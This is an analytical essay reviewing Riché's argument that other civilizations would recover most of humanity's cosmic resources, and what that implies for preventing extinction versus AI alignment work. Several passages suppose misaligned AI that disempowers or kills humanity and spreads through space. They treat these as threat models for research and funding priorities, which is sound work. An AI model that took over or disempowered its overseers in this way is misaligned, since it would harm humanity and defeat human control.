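Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that we should prefer that our own descendants settle space. What we would want after careful reflection probably depends in part on human culture and the human brain, so it should overlap more with what our descendants want than with what another civilization would want. Since future agents will have powerful tools for getting what they want, even a moderate difference in overlap could matter a great deal. This is one way human founders could double the chance of a very good future, as in the example with 2% and 1%.

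The argument is strongest for moral anti-realists, who think there are no moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. If such truths existed, aliens and humans might both discover them, but without them there is less reason to expect aliens to end up with your values. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and an anti-realist, said in the forum discussion that he saw no reason for even humans to converge on one moral view, except by coincidence or through processes that don't track moral truth. He expected wide agreement that unnecessary suffering is worth preventing when doing so requires little sacrifice, but continued disagreement about population ethics and about which beings are conscious.

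If humans disagree that much, being human may not be much of an advantage. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, thought that perhaps a handful of people at most share his exact values. When MacAskill asked how likely people were to converge on what is right, John roughly estimated a chance of 10^-8 that they would come to share his exact tastes and 2.4 × 10^-6 that they would converge on some moral or religious truth. Aliens could presumably find that truth too, so less than half a percent of the total depends on human tastes. John also described a less pessimistic possibility, in which people who reason as he does control about 1/600 of future resources, but nobody knows whether alien societies would contain such people.

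Favouring humanity therefore makes most sense for someone whose values are common among humans and rare among other intelligent species. This might describe a person who mainly wants the universe to contain friendship and humour. Riché's main answer is that impartial longtermists should not give human values special treatment, but he thinks the evidence for convergence also makes the hypothesis relevant to less impartial people.

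### Would aliens be conscious?

The astrobiologist who objected to basing donations on the density of aliens also worried that aliens might behave in complex ways without experiencing anything. Under classical utilitarianism, a civilization without experiences has no value, however well its members cooperate. Riché agreed that this possibility makes humanity more important but expected the effect to be limited.

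Even a small doubt about whether other civilizations would be conscious affects the estimate. If humanity's civilization were certain to be conscious and others had a 10% chance of not being, the ratio would fall to 0.9 even if they were otherwise equal. However, humanity's civilization may consist mostly of AIs, and participants in the forum discussion disagreed about whether AIs would be conscious. If humanity's civilization had a 70% chance of being conscious and others had a 60% chance, the ratio would be 0.86.

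A participant posting as finm offered some evidence that consciousness isn't a rare accident. Octopuses seem to be conscious, and their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a simple worm. Either the worm was not conscious and consciousness has evolved more than once, or it was conscious and a very basic nervous system is enough. This is some reason to expect aliens to be conscious, though they may have something quite different from the neurons that octopuses and humans both have.

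The astrobiologist was still unwilling to bet that aliens would be conscious without testing them against a perfect theory of consciousness, because a universe without experience would be such a great loss. That standard is much stricter than expected value. Someone who maximizes expected value should reduce their estimate of the aliens' value in proportion to the doubt, rather than treat them as worthless until proven conscious.

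### Influence over our own future

John objected that we have some control over humanity's future and none over the future of aliens. Riché's answer about expected totals did not satisfy John, because he thinks the best futures are vastly better than middling ones.

MacAskill supposed that humanity's future is worth V, and that if we all worked on it we could raise it to V+ or lower it to V-. He then asked which of these values we should assume for aliens. Choosing V seemed arbitrary to him, and he thought we should compare our prospects with those of a randomly drawn civilization. If we can change the value of our future, we may have reason to think it is much better or worse than that civilization's.

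Riché replied that this is probably not a big issue as long as the three values differ by less than about 1%, and that larger differences may arise only once we know more about the effects of our actions. Taken literally, this reply undermines Riché's recommendation. If everyone's combined effort could improve humanity's future by only 1%, cutting the chance of extinction by about six percentage points would do as much good, even if others recovered 84% of the resources and used them equally well.

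Riché didn't need to say this, because two students can have the same expected exam mark even though each can raise it by studying. Alien civilizations presumably also contain people who try to improve their futures, so the fair comparison is between humanity and other civilizations given the effort each is likely to make. MacAskill's point still applies if we learn that humanity is making an unusually large or small effort.

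### Does ignorance imply equality?

The commenter who doubted that we can tell whether work on extinction risk does good or harm had a more radical view, that perhaps no precise estimate is justified. On this view, assuming that aliens are worth as much as humans is no better supported than assuming that they are worth half as much.

Someone who thinks this way might replace Riché's best guess with the whole range from 0.25 to 2. If others recover 84% of the resources, the neutrality ratio then ranges from 0.21 to 1.68. Human extinction would destroy most of the value at stake if the ratio were 0.21, but would make the long-term future more valuable if it were 1.68, because humanity would otherwise take space from better civilizations.

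Riché could answer that we deal with this kind of ignorance all the time. If we know that a coin is biased but not which way, we can reasonably treat heads and tails as equally likely. But this is reasonable because every reason to suspect a bias towards heads is matched by an identical reason to suspect one towards tails. The evidence about human and alien civilizations isn't symmetrical in this way. Our compassion, our factory farms and our certainty that we ourselves are conscious are different kinds of evidence, and they may not cancel out.

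## What the estimates imply for preventing extinction and aligning AI

If other civilizations would recover 84% of the resources humanity leaves, and would produce 90% as much value with each unit, the neutrality ratio is 0.84 × 0.90, or about 0.75, the figure Riché uses in the final post of the series. At that ratio, human extinction would destroy only a quarter of the value of humanity's future in space, so preventing it would do a quarter of the long-term good it would do if space otherwise stayed empty. If other civilizations would recover only 64% of the resources, the conservative estimate, the ratio is about 0.58 and preventing extinction would do 42% as much good.

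### Three possible futures

To compare preventing extinction with other goals, Riché built a small model with three outcomes. Humanity creates an aligned space-faring civilization, which is worth 1, or a misaligned one, which is worth 0, or none at all. In the last case, other civilizations settle the space and produce some value C. Write S for the chance that humanity becomes space-faring and P(A|S) for P(aligned GIVEN space-faring). The expected value of the future is then:

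U = S × P(A|S) + (1 - S) × C

Since a misaligned civilization is worth nothing, P(A|S) is also the expected value of humanity's civilization if it reaches space. C is therefore 0.75 × P(A|S).

In Riché's optimistic scenario, humanity has a 50% chance of alignment. Aligned civilizations always reach space, and misaligned ones do so half the time. Out of 100 futures, 50 have an aligned civilization in space, 25 have a misaligned one, and in 25 nobody leaves Earth. So S is 0.75, P(A|S) is 50/75, or about 0.67, and C is 0.5.

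Preventing an extinction adds 0.67 on average from humanity's civilization, but other civilizations lose the chance to produce 0.5, so the net gain is 0.17. Keeping a misaligned civilization out of space gains 0.5, because others use the space instead. Turning a misaligned civilization into an aligned one gains 1. If space stayed empty without humanity, preventing an extinction would gain 0.67, keeping a misaligned civilization out of space would gain 0, and aligning it would still gain 1.

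Riché assumes that humanity's choices are not correlated with its neighbours', so he holds C constant when humanity improves its own chance of alignment. This assumption is hard to reconcile with his suspicion that our choices are correlated with those of many other civilizations. If the neighbours' chances improved along with ours, alignment work would be worth 25% more in the optimistic scenario.

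### What the model recommends

These gains don't account for how hard each change is to make. Riché assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. Raising the odds by a tenth moves a probability of 50% to 52.4%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. For small efforts, the change is proportional to p(1 - p), where p is the starting probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 99%. Multiplying each gain by its p(1 - p) gives the results below. In the pessimistic scenario, the chance of alignment is 1% instead of 50%. The percentages compare each goal with the best one in its column.

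| Goal | Optimistic, ratio 0 | Optimistic, ratio 0.75 | Pessimistic, ratio 0 | Pessimistic, ratio 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 0.12 (56%) | 0.03 (14%) | 0.005 (26%) | 0.001 (6%) |
| Keep misaligned AI out of space ("Plan B") | 0 (0%) | 0.12 (56%) | 0 (0%) | 0.004 (19%) |
| Raise P(aligned GIVEN space-faring) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.22 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Raise P(aligned AND space-faring) | 0.17 (78%) | 0.13 (57%) | 0.012 (63%) | 0.010 (53%) |

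Alignment work, which raises the conditional probability, comes first in every column, including the two where space stays empty without humanity. In these scenarios, it leads even without the hypothesis, which widens the lead. In the optimistic scenario with a ratio of zero, extinction work would have to be 1.8 times as easy as the model assumes to tie with alignment work. With a ratio of 0.75, it would have to be seven times as easy.

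The last row represents what Riché takes to be the present aim of AI safety work. Its score is the average of the first and third rows, because Riché assumes that people with this aim split their effort equally between preventing extinction and improving alignment. He admits it is hard to tell how they actually divide it. If most AI safety work already aims at the conditional probability, the hypothesis supports what the field is doing and changes little.

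The ranking can change for someone who thinks extinction is more likely than misalignment, a case that Riché's two scenarios leave out. For example, someone might expect that out of 100 futures, 72 have an aligned civilization in space, 8 have a misaligned one, and 20 have none. By the table's formulas, preventing extinction then scores 0.144 if space would otherwise stay empty, compared with 0.09 for alignment. With a ratio of 0.75, preventing extinction scores 0.036 and falls below alignment, so the hypothesis matters most to people with beliefs like these.

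The hypothesis matters least to people who think the extinction of all intelligent life on Earth is very unlikely. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, MacAskill estimated a 1% to 5% chance of a catastrophe this century after which no technological species would ever evolve on Earth again. The participant posting as finm put the chance of literal extinction this century well below 1%, partly because surviving AIs would count as intelligent life. If S is 97% and two thirds of space-faring futures are aligned, preventing extinction scores only 9% as much as the best option even without aliens, and the hypothesis lowers that to 2%.

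Riché gives several reasons to think S is not that close to one. An AI might be able to destroy humanity before it could survive on its own, since intellectual work will probably be automated before the manual work that keeps machines running. Conflicts between AIs might happen too fast for either side to think carefully, and developers may train early AIs not to care about their own survival. These reasons make the possibility worth taking seriously, but they don't show that the two scenarios are right to assume nobody leaves Earth in a quarter or half of futures.

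### If you don't count your copies

Most of these implications no longer hold under causal decision theory. In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025), Riché finds the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis mostly incorrect under that theory, which pushes the neutrality ratio towards zero. The columns with a ratio of zero then apply, and extinction work is worth four times as much as at a ratio of 0.75. Plan B is worth nothing, because no other civilization would use the space that a misaligned AI would have taken.

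If humanity went extinct, another species on Earth could later replace some of the lost value. Riché's rough figures implied a 40% chance that another space-faring species would evolve here in time. If it used resources 90% as well as humanity, the ratio would be about 0.36 in an otherwise empty universe, and preventing a pandemic that killed only humans would keep 64% of its value.

### Plan B and the value of misaligned AI

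Riché uses "Plan B" to mean work on influencing the future if alignment fails. It aims partly to make a misaligned AI less likely to spread through space and take resources from civilizations that might have used them well. Riché calls releasing such an AI "strongly negative".

The model quantifies his answer to John, who compared this to leaving space to aliens. In the optimistic scenario, space is worth 0.5 on average if left to others and 0 if taken by a misaligned AI.

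Riché concludes that Plan B has about as much impact as raising P(aligned AND space-faring). That is true in the optimistic scenario, where Plan B scores 56% and raising the probability scores 57%, but not in the pessimistic one, where they score 19% and 53%. If humanity is typical and nearly always fails at alignment, other civilizations nearly always fail too, so leaving them more room achieves little.

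Even the match in the optimistic scenario depends on the choice of formula. The table's figures are reproduced only if Plan B's gain is multiplied by p(1 - p), where p is the chance that a misaligned civilization stays home, and alignment's gain by the same expression with P(A|S) as p. But Riché's explanation of the method uses different factors, based on S for Plan B and on the overall chance of alignment for alignment work. With those factors, Plan B scores 38% in both scenarios, against 56% for the combined target.

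The lower figure seems better supported. Before applying the tractability factors, Riché rescales the gains so that equal efforts change overall probability by equal amounts. If effort instead acts directly on the odds of each conditional probability, the rescaling should be dropped, and Plan B again scores 38%. In general, Plan B's score is then the neutrality ratio multiplied by the chance that a misaligned civilization does not colonize space, here 0.75 × 0.5.

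Assigning misaligned AI a value of zero is a compromise between opposing views. Riché notes that Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano have argued that misaligned AI may create positive value, while Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo have mentioned that it may create negative value. If a misaligned civilization from Earth has positive value, so do the aliens' misaligned civilizations, and C rises a little. In the optimistic scenario, keeping a misaligned AI out of space still does good unless its civilization would be worth at least two thirds as much as an aligned one. In the pessimistic scenario, that threshold is below 6%. Someone who expects alignment to fail almost everywhere therefore needs to be very sure that misaligned AI is worthless before supporting Plan B.

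If misaligned AI creates negative value, for example by filling space with suffering, its expansion would be worse than leaving space empty. Plan B, which would keep such an AI from spreading into space, would then do good even if no other civilization ever arrived.

Riché adds that Plan B should appeal to people who think humanity is unusually bad at alignment or has unusually worrying values. If C stays at 0.5, as in the optimistic scenario, but only 2% of humanity's space-faring futures are aligned, Plan B scores about six times as high as alignment work. Preventing extinction then does harm, because humanity would take space from much better civilizations. Pessimism about alignment in general, rather than about humans in particular, weakens the case for Plan B.

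It is unclear whether anyone could carry out the plan. Riché suggests training AIs from the start towards the values we would want a misaligned AI to have, such as indifference to settling space. If alignment succeeds, the AI will accept correction and its developers can replace those values with better ones. But the fallback has to work in exactly the cases where training has failed. Finnveden, whom Riché quotes, made a similar point: if AIs disempower humanity even though we trained them to be nice, we evidently didn't have much control over their values.

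### What would funders change?

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in the effective altruism community in 2024. Riché estimated from its grant records that it gave 4.0% of that year's grant budget to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI. Another 15.7% went to building the wider field of work on global catastrophes, and roughly half of those grants, by number, were for AI safety. Riché also estimated that from 2022 to 2024, grants for extinction risks other than AI averaged up to half the amount for AI safety.

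Based on 2024 figures, moving three quarters of the biosecurity money to AI would have raised the AI budget by only about 16%. The hypothesis doesn't justify cutting biosecurity that much, because the near-term reasons for preventing pandemics remain.

Which projects people pursue within AI safety may matter more than how they divide effort between AI and biosecurity. Riché speculates that some work on preventing catastrophes caused by early AI systems could lose value, though he doubts that any of it would turn out to be harmful.

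### The debate in March 2025

In the EA Forum's debate week on extinction and better futures (*Existential Choices Debate Week*, 2025), "extinction" meant only the end of all intelligent life from Earth. If an AI killed every human and then lived well, that would therefore count as survival.

MacAskill predicted that this would confuse people, because it counts most AI alignment work as improving the future, although many supporters see it as preventing extinction. He suggested separating four aims: ensuring that there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. Riché's argument reduces the value of the first aim. Plan B doesn't fit neatly into any of the four, since it aims to give some AI-controlled futures less space.

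Several people who voted for preventing extinction did so because they thought better futures would be much harder to bring about. Others doubted that one had to choose between the two goals. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that few projects predictably favor one goal over the other, and that arguing in public about trading off extinction against other goals could alienate allies. According to a short EA Forum post, activities that serve both goals seem to have more leverage over the quality of the future than activities aimed at quality alone.

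Riché replied to another critic that two common objections conflict. Some people say that the same projects help both to prevent extinction and to align AI, and others say that the two goals differ enormously in tractability. If the same projects serve both goals, one goal can't be much more tractable than the other. This is fair up to a point, but the two goals could share the same best project and have different next best ones, which matter to a funder deciding where to put an extra dollar.

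One participant asked what anyone would do differently, and another found it surprisingly hard to think of important examples. A more careful transition to very powerful AI would help with both goals. If better futures matter more, work on the rights and welfare of digital minds becomes more important relative to work on asteroids and supervolcanoes.

### The case for better futures without aliens

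MacAskill favoured better futures too, but he thought the possibility of aliens would reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. A neutrality ratio of 0.75 reduces it by a factor of four. That can change which of two causes ranks higher if they are close, but other differences between them may be far larger.

MacAskill expects governments and the public to spend much more on preventing extinction as the dangers become obvious, because people don't want to die. Hardly anyone has a comparable interest in how humanity's descendants use resources outside the solar system, so he expects work on influencing that use to stay extraordinarily neglected even if evidence of its importance grows.

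MacAskill answered the worry that nobody knows how to improve the long-term future by saying that people had said the same about AI takeover. Early on, he was very sceptical that anyone could make progress on it, and there were almost no organizations to work for or fund. That changed over a decade as people did research and built institutions. The precedent is encouraging, but MacAskill picked this field because it succeeded, and some fields that look hopeless at first never make progress.

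MacAskill also argued that survival might secure only a small part of the value that is possible. If value grows in proportion to resources, and only a tiny share of the ways to use a galaxy come close to the best, then most futures in which humanity survives lose nearly all of that value. Improving how a civilization uses space would then gain far more than ensuring that it gets there, even if there are no aliens. The same reasoning favours Riché's conditional probability, but only for people who accept that value keeps growing with resources, which MacAskill doubts.

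*Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, the research organization where MacAskill works, argues that reducing existential risk should not be the overriding goal. Making it the overriding goal makes most sense if nearly every future is either close to the best or close to worthless. One reason to doubt this is that different groups may divide up future resources. If groups with good values ended up with 30% of the galaxies and others wasted the rest, raising the first groups' share to 40% would increase the value of the future by a third without preventing any catastrophe.

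All of this requires improvements made now to last. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas better values and institutions may fade over thousands of years unless something locks them in. MacAskill thinks such a lock-in is quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Very capable AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, or star systems could prove so much easier to defend than to attack that whoever settles one first keeps it. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he had not thought about it much. If he is right and most improvements fade, aliens would still make extinction less of a loss, but there would be little reason to expect work on better futures to do more good than preventing extinction.
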